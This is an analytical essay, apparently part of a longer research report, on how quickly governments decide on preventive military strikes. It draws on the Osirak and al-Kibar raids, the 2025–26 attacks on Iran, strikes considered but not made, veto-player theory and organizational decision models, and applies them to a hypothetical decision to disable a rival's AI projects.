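*Time* counted five attack dates, including June 7. *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (The Times of Israel, 2021) reports a sixth, May 31, which comes from a note that Israel declassified decades later. In it, the army chief postponed the attack from May 31 to June 7, so Begin's order of June 5 probably confirmed a date that the military had already chosen.

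Israel may have been ready even before the cabinet's decision. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, reported in late September 1980 that Israel seemed tempted to attack under cover of the Iran-Iraq War. Iranian planes hit the reactor the next day and did little damage, but the foreign technicians left. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a cable sent two days after the Israeli raid, Lewis (1981) was convinced that Israel had planned an earlier strike and called it off because the Iranians attacked first.

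The technicians returned in early 1981, and in May Begin's office received reports that Iraq might start the reactor as early as the first week of July. Bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material. Begin also faced an election on June 30 and doubted that Peres would order the raid if Peres won. Lewis found the argument about a narrow window credible, though he thought electoral considerations were "not totally absent". The risk of a leak was becoming another reason to hurry, since a former defense minister who disliked the plan had told an opposition politician about it on May 22.

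A change of government can send a decision back to the recognition stage even when diplomats and intelligence agencies still have the relevant information. Begin asked President Carter for help on July 17, 1980, and waited 36 days for a reply, which did not reassure him. Ambassador Lewis repeatedly warned Washington that Israel might attack, but the exchanges lapsed after December, when Carter was about to leave office. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* says the incoming Reagan administration lost or dismissed Lewis's warnings, and that Begin probably took its silence as consent.

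### Al-Kibar

In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence noticed a large, well-hidden building in the Syrian desert. By November 1 it thought the building was probably part of a nuclear program. Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, disagreed because he thought Syria lacked the skill to build a reactor (Wertman 2022, *When Israel Destroyed Syria’s Nuclear Reactor*).

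The argument ended in early March 2007, when Mossad copied files from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was in Vienna. The files included about three dozen photographs from inside the building, some of which showed North Korean workers. Dagan reported to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on March 8, according to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), or on March 13, according to Wertman. By either account, Israel had been able to see the building from above for more than half a year before officials were convinced of its purpose.

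Olmert immediately decided to destroy the reactor. The defense minister, the army chief and the heads of the intelligence services signed secrecy agreements and met most Fridays from late March to early September. They had to work out how to attack without starting a war, and whether the United States might do it for them.

Israel told the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, about the reactor on April 18. President Bush wanted to be sure of the evidence after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. American agencies compared the Israeli photographs with satellite images, and a CIA team assigned to look for flaws concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor." Meanwhile, a small committee of deputies drafted options, and more senior officials discussed them on several Tuesday afternoons.

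The CIA was certain that the building was a reactor but had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons program, because nobody could find the plant that Syria would need to extract plutonium. Bush decided he could not justify an attack without a firmer finding. Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice also feared a regional war, and only Vice President Dick Cheney favored a strike. On July 13, 86 days after Gates learned of the reactor, Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy. Faster photo analysis would have shortened this period but probably not changed Bush's decision, because by the end both governments agreed that the building was a reactor.

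The Israeli military told the security cabinet in early June that it was ready. Ehud Barak became defense minister in the middle of the month and wanted more time. He agreed that Israel should destroy the reactor, but complained that one of the two available plans might fail and that the other might well start a war. He told the planners to find a better option. Olmert suspected him of waiting for an official report on the 2006 Lebanon war, which might force Olmert from office and let Barak take credit for the raid. The air force commander found it hard to believe that a former prime minister would do this.

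At a cabinet meeting on August 1, a general began to read out the military's recommendation to attack soon. Barak ordered him to stop, so Olmert took the general's notes and read them to the ministers himself. Isaac Herzog, one of those ministers, thought a second meeting on August 8 settled the question. The cabinet held its formal vote on September 5, with one abstention, and left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister. They approved an attack that night, and the planes took off before midnight.

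Israel took about six months after Dagan's report to decide on the strike, but only hours to give the final approvals. By then it had new reasons to hurry. Soil samples from the site contained traces of uranium, which suggested that the reactor would soon start operating, and on September 4 the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about the reactor.

### The attacks on Iran

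Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, but it had no bomb heavy enough to reach Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. The United States had known about Fordow since at least 2009 and had prepared a 30,000-pound bomb for such targets. Around June 17, President Trump approved plans for an attack but withheld the final order. On June 19, his press secretary said he would decide within two weeks. The United States attacked Fordow and two other sites on June 21.

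The two-week window may have been partly a ruse, since the air force also sent decoy bombers west over the Pacific. The strike bombers left Missouri around midnight on June 20 and flew for about 18 hours. Trump could have recalled them on the way, so the date of his final order depends on whether that means his permission to take off or his last chance to turn them back.

The attack came very quickly, four days after the plan was approved, but American officers had studied the target for some 16 years, Israel had already damaged Iran's air defenses, and Trump's envoys had been negotiating with Iran since April. Trump was choosing whether to join a war that Israel had started, and the main parts of the plan already existed.

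The decision to attack Iran again in 2026 is harder to date. In early January Trump threatened to intervene if Iran killed protesters, and over the following weeks he sent more forces to the region while his envoys negotiated over the nuclear program. On February 18, Ravid (2026) noted in *Trump moves closer to a major war with Iran* that there was little public debate about an operation that could be the most consequential in a decade. The war began ten days later, although Britain had refused to let its bases be used for the attack.

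Before the war, Trump's officials told him that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz and hit American troops, and that its government might survive an attempt to overthrow it, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump's ignored warnings, beaming applause and private fuming exposed* (2026) reports that he was still consulting a senior official days before the attack. The president therefore seems to have received good advice and not taken it, and another month of deliberation might have produced only more of the same advice.

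A government may also have to make more decisions after it orders an attack. By late August, after six months of war with Iran and failed diplomacy, Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade. On November 5, he met his national security team and said another decision on the war was coming "soon" (Ravid 2026, *Trump meets with national security team, says Iran war decision coming "soon"*). If an attack on a rival's AI projects only partly worked, the government would have to decide whether to attack again, and the rival could rebuild or retaliate in the meantime.

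### Doubt, preparation and deadlines

Before these attacks, governments spent some of the time doubting the evidence or the wisdom of attacking, and some preparing forces. At other times a government was ready and fairly sure, but saw no reason to act before a certain date. Better evidence can reduce doubt, and earlier planning can shorten preparation. Waiting for a date needs no remedy as long as the government has judged the date correctly and could act sooner if it had to.

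Israel clearly chose to wait when it cancelled the raid planned for November 1980. Iraq could not finish the reactor without its foreign technicians, so Israel lost nothing by leaving it alone until they came back. The February and May postponements happened because Yadin and Peres thought the attack or its timing was unwise. Preparation explains less of the delay than one might expect from the months Israeli pilots spent practicing on a full-scale model of the site. The extra practice probably made the raid safer, but the government would hardly have set a date in November 1980 if the air force had been unable to attack by then.

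In the al-Kibar case, doubt accounted for most of the 86 days in Washington. Israel's delay over the summer is harder to classify because Barak said it was for preparation, Olmert thought the real reason was political, and everyone was watching the reactor. The military had recommended attacking no later than September or October. Israel wanted to avoid bombing a working reactor because its atomic energy committee estimated that contamination of the Euphrates would endanger millions of people.

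Both raids came shortly before the expected start-up, so the deadline probably determined much of their timing. The raid on Iraq was delayed by months after the technicians left. When the journalist's question threatened to expose the plan for Syria, the cabinet vote, the final approval and the takeoff all happened within a day. If Iraq had been due to start its reactor in January 1981, Begin would probably have attacked sooner. The seven months after his cabinet's decision therefore overstate how long his government needed.

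But waiting until the last moment is also risky. Barak's arrival reopened a question that had seemed nearly settled, and every extra month gave someone a chance to leak the plan. The start-up dates were estimates, and if Iraq or Syria had moved faster than expected, the reactor might have been running before Israel struck.

An AI project gives fewer outward signs than a reactor that a deadline is close. Spies could look for fuel, technicians and cooling canals at a reactor, but the hypothetical laboratory has only an estimate that its rival will catch up in July. The nearest equivalent to a reactor starting up would be the rival finishing its model and copying it to many data centers. Destroying one data center would then achieve little, and a government might not learn of the copying until weeks later. Without a visible deadline, officials may behave more like Truman's committee on the hydrogen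 bomb, which let weeks pass between meetings.

### Strikes considered but not made

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until the Soviet test four years later, and some Americans wanted to keep that monopoly by force. In early 1946, General Leslie Groves argued that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to build atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The government instead proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations that June, but the talks failed.

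An attack would have been difficult despite the American nuclear monopoly. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and few aircraft that could carry them. Its stockpile passed a hundred bombs only around the time the monopoly ended. American officials did not know where all the Soviet facilities were, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. Officials also thought they had more time than they did, because the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

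Decision latency is hard to define for this case because no formal proposal for a preventive attack seems to have reached Truman for a decision. He also rejected the idea on principle, and in a September 1950 radio address he called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Washington was not trying to reach such a decision for most of the four-year period, so it would be misleading to say that it took four years and ran out of time.

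The American government seriously studied an attack on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964. The options included small nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting China's program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one on October 16.

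After those 14 months of on-and-off study, the officials reached a clear decision before the deadline. They chose not to attack China because of the likely harms, not because they had moved too slowly, and they later found the result tolerable.

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors found irregularities at its plants. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading reactor fuel that could have yielded plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the reactor site at Yongbyon. Defense Secretary William Perry later said that he and his colleagues were prepared to risk a war, which American commanders expected to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. On June 16, President Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former President Jimmy Carter called from North Korea to say that the country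 would freeze its nuclear program. The United States and North Korea signed an agreement in October.

Clinton's case differs from Johnson's because diplomacy ended the deliberation before Clinton had to choose whether to strike. Nobody knows whether another month of deliberation would have led to an attack. Even an approved strike may not happen. Fuhrmann reports that Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans in the 1980s to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant, but the government called off the raid at the "last minute".

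### How completed strikes distort the average

Measuring delay only in strikes that took place makes governments look faster than they are. Suppose many governments each discuss a preventive strike, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to it in any given month. With no deadline, they would take 20 months on average to agree. Now suppose the rival finishes its weapon after 12 months, which ends the discussion. About 54% of the governments never attack, and those that do take an average of just under six months. A historian who studied only the attacks would estimate the average delay at less than a third of the 20 months, because the slower governments ran out of time.

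Johnson's advisers decided against attacking China's weapons program, so counting the case as an attack that would eventually have come would exaggerate the delay. It helps to separate the chance that a government ever agrees to strike from the time it takes when it does. The historical record is also biased toward slow decisions, because an idea that a minister dismissed in an afternoon may have left no documents, while a year of committee meetings leaves many.

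The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to reduce the problem by assembling a dataset of the times between 1941 and 2000 when states either attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it (*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, 2009). They found that governments were more likely to attack if they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Contrary to earlier arguments, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

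This finding seems to conflict with the cases of China and North Korea, where the expected cost of a war clearly weighed on American officials. Fuhrmann lists high military costs among the reasons the United States held back in both crises. But a factor can decide individual cases without predicting the pattern across sixty years. The dataset is also better at explaining why governments attack than how quickly they decide to.

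Most of the attacks were part of wars already under way. Fuhrmann's survey, written before the strikes on Iran, lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Many took place during the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War or the conflicts between Iraq and the United States. He describes only the two Israeli raids as bolts from the blue. Anyone using the dataset to predict an attack on Chinese AI projects would also have to allow for China's ability to respond with nuclear weapons, which it has had since 1964 and the countries attacked did not have.

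For a laboratory with 40 days, the average delay matters less than the chance that an order comes in time. Among the four attacks and the three that never happened, only the American decision of June 2025 clearly came within 40 days, and only if the count starts on June 13, when Israel went to war. The 2026 decision may have as well, depending on when Trump began to seriously consider an attack. In both years the president already had suitable bombers, known targets and a military that had planned for war with Iran for decades.

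## Whether centralized states decide faster

American procedures for ordering an attack involve many people, so a one-party state such as China might decide sooner. The hypothesis is that a government with fewer veto points takes less time to get from a proposal to an order. It doesn't cover the time leaders need to learn of a new capability or the time needed to carry out the order.

### Veto player theory

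The main theory behind the claim comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), he calls veto points *veto players* and applies the idea to any change in policy. Some veto players get their power from a constitution, as the American president, House and Senate do. Others, such as the parties in a coalition government, get it because the government needs their votes.

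Suppose that 0 means leaving a rival's AI projects alone and 10 means destroying all of them. A president would most like an 8, and the company that runs the model would most like a 6. An ally whose data center the company needs would most like a 2. Tsebelis assumes that each player prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The ally will therefore accept any attack below 4 rather than do nothing. The other two would accept that as well, so the three can agree only on an attack between 0 and 4. If the president can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the result will be close to 4.

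Adding a fourth player who wants a 5 changes nothing, because the existing players already rule out everything the newcomer would reject, but adding one who wants a 0 makes any attack impossible. Counting signatures is therefore a poor way to compare governments without also knowing how much the signatories disagree.

Veto player theory is about how far policy can move, and only indirectly about how long the move takes. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that with a single veto player, policy may change a great deal but need not. Three veto players who agree could all sign in an afternoon, while a dictator can hesitate for months. Some evidence suggests that removing vetoes speeds up decisions. Until 1987, any member government could in practice block European Community legislation. The members then began to decide many questions by qualified majority, and within five years they had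 passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. They had also just committed to that market, so the voting rule probably doesn't fully explain the faster pace.

### What subordinates leave out

A leader who can decide alone still depends on other people for information. In an autocracy, an official who reports a failure may be fired or imprisoned, and nobody outside the hierarchy can safely publish the news. If a report must pass through five officials and each has an 80% chance of passing it on honestly, it reaches the leader intact only about a third of the time. So even a leader who decides quickly may start late or rely on false information.

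Democracies have this problem too, as OpenAI's internal warnings and General Groves's handling of the scientists' petition show. But they have more ways for bad news to get past a frightened or stubborn official, through journalists, legislators and courts.

China's reforms suggest that speed and good information can work against each other. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) write in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* that in the 1980s China's leaders punished officials less often for backing ideas that lost. Officials argued more boldly for their proposals and gathered more evidence for them, which also gave the leadership more arguments to settle.

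President Xi Jinping has reduced the number of people who lead China's armed forces. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. After earlier dismissals, this left only Xi and one other member on the Central Military Commission, which had seven members in 2022. Fewer people could then object to an order, but an officer who doubted that a cyberattack would work had a clear reason to keep quiet.

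### Bargaining inside the Chinese government

Chinese ministries and provinces often bargain with one another much as American agencies do. Lieberthal and Lampton's book calls this *fragmented authoritarianism*. A ministry and a province can hold the same rank, so neither can give the other orders, and a large project may need the consent of several such bodies. In the 1980s many of them gained money of their own, which made them less dependent on Beijing. The book compares the model to the account of bureaucratic politics in *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison's study of how Kennedy's government handled the Cuban missile crisis.

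The model has limits that matter for a secret attack. It describes authority below the very top of the system and is based mostly on interviews in economic agencies. Foreign scholars had little access to the security services and no regular access to ministers. The book describes the army as virtually a separate state, directly under the party leadership, so an order to attack might avoid most of the bargaining.

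The fragmented authoritarianism model is also old. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines whether it still fits under Xi by looking at his policy of bringing civilian high-tech industry and the military closer together. Xi put himself in charge of a central commission for that policy in 2017, which suggests that the ministries were not cooperating well enough without one. The Diplomat (2022) still used the model to explain why local governments had trouble carrying out China's strict pandemic policy.

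### Decisions about strategic technology

| Decision | Proposal | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese atomic bomb program | January 14–15, 1955 | Approved January 15 | A day or two |
| Chinese committee to coordinate the bomb program | October 30, 1962 | Mao approved it November 3 | 4 days |
| Soviet satellite | May 1954 | Approved January 1956 | 20 months |
| Soviet national computer network | 1962 | The Politburo approved only a reduced version in October 1970 | About 8 years |
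| China's "AI Plus" plan | March 2024 | Published August 2025 | 17 months |
| Chinese ban on Meta's purchase of Manus | December 2025 | April 2026 | About 4 months |

China's decision to build a nuclear bomb is the best evidence that centralized states decide faster. Geologists had found uranium in southern China in 1954, and the United States was making nuclear threats over Taiwan. On January 14, 1955, Premier Zhou Enlai questioned a physicist and a geologist. The next day they briefed Mao Zedong and other senior leaders, who decided to start a program. Mao had asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for nuclear help in October 1954, so the meeting probably confirmed what he already wanted.

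Senior leaders reopened the decision in 1961, during a famine and after Soviet aid had ended, arguing over whether to suspend the program. The ministries also cooperated poorly. In October 1962 General Luo Ruiqing proposed a committee under Zhou with the power to direct them, and Mao approved it within days. Mao could settle a question very quickly once it reached him, but he needed the committee to make everyone below him act as quickly. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, almost ten years after the first decision.

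The Soviet cases give much less support to the idea that centralized governments decide faster. After the Second World War, the Soviet aviation ministry was busy with jet aircraft and did not want responsibility for captured German rockets. The armaments ministry took them on, and Stalin signed the decree for a rocket program in May 1946, a year after Germany's surrender. When the rocket designer Sergei Korolev proposed a satellite in May 1954, military officials saw it as a distraction from missiles. The government approved it only in January 1956, six months after the United States announced plans for its own.

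In the early 1950s, Soviet publications attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a reactionary pseudoscience, although the military kept building computers. The field became respectable after 1955, but its supporters then met resistance from other officials. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, proposed sharing military computers with civilian planners. The army rejected the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov began promoting a national network for managing the economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and the proposal did not reach the Politburo until 1970, when the finance minister helped defeat the full version. Although the Soviet Union was a one-party state, several officials and institutions could in practice block a decision, and its leaders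 did not care enough about the network to overrule them.

China's recent handling of AI has also been fast in some ways and slow in others. The government was quick to recognize DeepSeek. The company's founder attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, and met Xi four weeks later. But the government took 17 months to publish a detailed plan for "AI Plus", an initiative to promote AI throughout the economy that Li had announced in March 2024.

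The Chinese government had conflicting aims on chips, because Chinese AI companies wanted the best American processors while officials wanted them to buy Chinese ones. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resume sales of its H20 chip to China. About two weeks later, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese customs officers reportedly blocked it in mid-January 2026, but by the end of the month the government had reportedly approved a first batch for several large companies. Officials could stop purchases with informal instructions, but they took about seven weeks to decide on the H200.

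Chinese authorities took longer over Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Meta announced in late December 2025 that it was buying the company. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would review the deal, and in April the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo it. None of these decisions was as urgent as an attack would be, but only the two bomb decisions clearly fit within the laboratory's 40 days, and Mao took a personal interest in both.

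### Evidence from the pandemic

In early 2020 nearly every government had to decide whether to close schools and restrict movement, which let researchers compare many of them. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies and that the most solid democracies were especially slow. *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* (Piazza and Stronko, 2020) also found that authoritarian governments reached their strictest measures sooner.

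Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied 36 mostly rich countries in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*. They estimated how likely a country that had not yet acted was to act on a given day, counting from its first case. Each extra point on a 100-point democracy scale lowered that chance by about 6% (hazard ratio 0.939). If the effect is constant, a ten-point gap would nearly halve it. But the result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048), and it came mainly from school and workplace closures.

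Imitation had a clearer effect. Each time another country in the region adopted a measure, a country's daily chance of adopting it rose by 32%, and about 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March. A government considering a secret attack would have no earlier decisions by its neighbors to copy.

Studies covering more countries weaken the case that autocracies act faster. *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues, 2021) analyzed school closures in up to 143 countries. Democracies again appeared slower, with a hazard ratio of 0.71 for a one-standard-deviation difference, but the plausible range ran from 0.44 to 1.14, so the true effect could be zero. *Do institutions matter in a crisis?* (Schmotz and Tansey) examined eleven kinds of measures in 186 countries, using 3,696 versions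 of its statistical models, and found no consistent difference between regimes in how quickly governments imposed restrictions.

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers counting from different dates. Suppose two countries both close their schools on March 16, but one found its first case on January 25 and the other on March 10. The first country took 51 days and the second took 6 if researchers count from the first case, but both took the same time if they count from the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency on January 30. Richer countries tended to detect the virus earlier, and many of them are democracies, so counting from the first case can make democracies look slow unless researchers adjust for early detection.

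*Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave* measures delays in 50 countries from the hundredth local case. It compares its results with a larger analysis that used a fixed date and found that democracies acted faster. The final version of that analysis, which covers up to 170 countries, adjusts for region and the spread of the virus. It estimates that moving from Turkey's level of democracy to Chile's shortened the wait for school closures by 8 to 11 days, perhaps because elected leaders feared blame for deaths. Countries with more effective administrations waited longer because they had milder measures to try first, so a slow closure could be a deliberate choice.

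The same analysis tested political constraints, which are closer to veto players than democracy is, and found no significant effect on timing. *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis* found that checks and balances made little difference to how strict governments were, because people rallied around their leaders. Any early advantage for autocracies may have been short. One study covered in the review *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) found that non-democracies were stricter before their first case but that democracies caught up within about a week.

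### The delay in Wuhan

These comparisons mostly begin after the world knew about the virus, so they leave out the period when poor information did the most harm. On December 27, 2019, a doctor in Wuhan reported several cases of unusual pneumonia to local health officials. The city announced an outbreak on December 31. On January 3 the police reprimanded another doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. For much of the next two weeks the city reported no new cases, while local and provincial politicians held their annual meetings. On January 20 the authorities publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people, and on January 23 they closed off the city.

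Wuhan locked down three days after the public confirmation and 27 days after the doctor's report. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed authorization to release information. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an *Economist* analysis that found lower death rates from epidemics in democracies and suggested that authoritarian governments are bad at handling problems that require the "free flow of information".

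Local concealment explains only part of China's delay in warning the public about COVID-19. Xi Jinping said he had given instructions about the outbreak on January 7, 2020, and on January 14 the national health minister privately warned provincial officials that it was the most serious challenge since the SARS epidemic of 2003. National leaders seem to have known enough to worry at least a week before they told the public, so poor information and a decision to stay quiet probably both added to the delay. Scientists also needed time to study a new virus.

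### Security decisions in democracies

A democracy can leave much of its pandemic response to states and localities, which *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* describes as the safest option for democracy, but its national government has to decide whether to attack a foreign power. An American president can order a covert operation without a vote in Congress, and Israel's cabinet approved its Syrian raid in secret. For such decisions, the United States may have as few formal veto players as China, so the difference in speed is probably smaller than for a new law or a lockdown.

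The larger difference may be in who controls the model. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue, whereas Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese executive would find it much harder to refuse. Faster compliance could save weeks if the government does not already have the system, but it would save little time if officials could not tell whether the company's claims about its model were true.

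### Misjudging a rival's speed

Suppose American officials believe that China could order an attack within three days of getting a comparable model, but it would need sixty. They would expect the danger about two months before it could begin, and might skip a legal review or a second test to save time. If Chinese officials noticed the rush, they would have a reason to shorten their own review. Underestimating a rival's speed is also dangerous, since a government may not have decided what to do by the time the rival attacks.

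Even if the laboratory were right that China decides slowly, it would not necessarily have more time to attack. China's engineers could use their new model to find and repair weaknesses in Chinese networks as soon as it worked, without waiting for Xi to authorize it. The American option to attack might therefore disappear in July, even though a Chinese attack was still months away.

An agreement to wait could reduce the pressure on both sides, but a government that can decide quickly can also back out of it quickly. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes a common view among political scientists that governments with fewer veto players adapt more easily but are less able to make commitments. American officials might therefore want a way to check that China was keeping its promise, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about a US president who can order an attack alone.

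During the Second World War, American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would get one first. German officials had decided by the summer of 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program. American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in November 1944, when they captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

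## Why organizations delay, and how delays add up

Democracies and one-party states can both be slow to decide, so part of the delay probably comes from features all large organizations share. Political scientists and management researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations about a decision to use a decisive AI capability. Some delay is sensible, since people who wait may learn something that changes their minds.

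### Routines and bargaining

On October 4, 1962, an American intelligence committee decided to photograph western Cuba from the air because reports pointed to Soviet missiles there. The successful flight took place ten days later. The State Department spent part of that time arguing for something less risky, such as drones. The Defense Department wanted air force officers to fly the mission in case the Soviets shot the plane down, while the CIA wanted to use its own pilots. The air force won, but its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes, which were better at evading missiles.

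The political scientist Graham Allison tells this story in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), where he compares three models of how governments act. The first treats a government as one person who picks the best available option and would delay only to learn more. The second treats it as a collection of organizations that follow existing routines. Routines make ordinary work reliable, but an unusual task may fit none of them or fall between two organizations, as the flight did. In the third model, officials with different interests bargain, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

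Under the first model, the government would delay a decision on the laboratory's proposal only for as long as the missing information was worth waiting for. Under the second, the delay would be long because no agency has a routine for disabling another country's AI projects. Officials would first argue about whose job it was, as they did over access to Mythos. Each agency would then probably offer a version of something it already knew how to do. When Kennedy's advisers asked for a limited air strike on the missiles, the air force proposed to bomb airports and storage depots as well, partly because it already had plans for dealing with Fidel Castro. Under the third model, the delay would depend on who stood to lose from the attack. A spy agency, for example, might lose its secret access to the rival's servers.

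These models are hard to test against one another because an analyst can describe almost any delay in terms of all three. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, which grew out of the same research. He thought the book had been influential but still did not explain the missile crisis.

### Threat, time and surprise

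Charles Hermann, another political scientist, thought that how officials decide depends on how they see the situation. *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (Hermann, 1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens something officials value highly, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Rating situations as high or low on threat, time pressure and surprise gives eight types. The five below are the most relevant to an AI decision.

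| Type | Threat | Time | Expected? | How officials decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | No | A few top officials choose with little information | Korea, 1950 |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Yes | They carry out an existing plan with small changes | Berlin airlift, 1948 |
| Innovative | High | Long | No | Able people look for new ideas but follow most normal procedures | Marshall Plan, 1947 |
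| Deliberative | High | Long | Yes | Agencies bargain over competing proposals | American rearmament, 1950 |
| Inertia | Low | Long | No | They discuss the matter and often decide nothing | French fleet's withdrawal from NATO, 1959 |

President Truman decided to send ground troops to Korea five days after his first meeting about the invasion. Hermann expected reflexive decisions to be faster still. In April 1948 the American commander in Germany proposed an airlift in case the Soviet Union cut off Berlin. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on June 24, he called for flights to start the next day.

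The same model could lead to a decision within a week or to none at all, depending on how officials saw the situation. A government that believed the laboratory's claims in March, and expected the rival to catch up in July, would probably see a crisis. A few senior people would then decide quickly, though Hermann expected people in that position to overreact or underreact. Officials who doubted the claims might see a surprising but minor development with plenty of time to spare, which is the inertia type, in which no agency takes charge.

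Hermann chose his examples to illustrate the types, so they do not test his theory. The theory also fits AI imperfectly, because a working model in American hands is an opportunity, and officials would feel threatened only when they thought about what the rival might do next.

A threat can also make people worse at deciding. Hermann argued in 1963 that an outside crisis may cause behavior inside an organization that hinders its response. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) reviewed earlier research and concluded that individuals, groups and organizations react to threats in similar ways. They take in less information, power moves to fewer and more senior people, and they fall back on the responses they know best.

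An order might come quickly under these conditions because fewer people would have to agree, but it might not be an order to attack. It might instead be for something familiar, such as training a better model at an AI company or restricting exports in the US government. The June order limiting Mythos to US citizens looks like an example.

Research since 1981 has not made the theory of threat rigidity much more precise. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) found that researchers still need to work out which threats make organizations rigid and under what conditions. Organizations may also be able to avoid the effect. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests borrowing methods from organizations that routinely handle danger, including the training that teaches airline crews to speak up and share information.

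### Crowded agendas

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) studies organizations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and changing membership, using universities as its main example. It compares a pending decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and favorite solutions they have at the time. For example, a meeting about a new building might turn into an argument about parking, salaries and the dean.

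They simulated this on a computer with ten decisions, twenty problems and ten people over twenty rounds. To make a decision, people had to put in enough energy to deal with every problem attached to it. In each round, both people and problems moved to whichever available decision seemed closest to completion. When problems needed little energy, the ten decisions stayed open for a combined 19.5 rounds on average. When each problem needed three times as much, the total rose to 46.1 rounds, or about 4.6 per decision.

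People often made decisions without solving any problems. Under the heavier load, they made 64% of completed decisions either before any problem had become attached to the decision or only after its problems had moved elsewhere. Important decisions were especially likely to be made in one of these ways.

The White House's handling of Mythos had some of these features, since officials faced the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and rivalries over AI policy at the same time. A proposal to attack a rival would probably attract arguments about export controls, military budgets and the power of AI companies. The garbage can model predicts a long wait followed by a sudden decision, perhaps while the main opponents are busy with something else. But a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and a president who believed in a July deadline could clear the agenda more easily than a university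 could.

### How long companies take

Major decisions in companies and public bodies usually take many months. *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision* (Hickson, 1986) drew on interviews about 150 such decisions, which took from one month to four years, and usually about twelve months. Most ran into interruptions. Hickson also warned that it is almost impossible to say exactly when a decision begins and ends, which makes decision latency hard to measure precisely.

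In *Sporadic, Fluid And Constricted Processes*, Cray, Mallory and colleagues (1988) sorted 136 decisions from 30 organizations into three types. Sporadic decisions stopped and started, fluid ones moved steadily through formal meetings, and constricted ones stayed within narrow channels. A secret plan to disable a rival would probably begin as a constricted decision and become sporadic once lawyers and government agencies heard of it.

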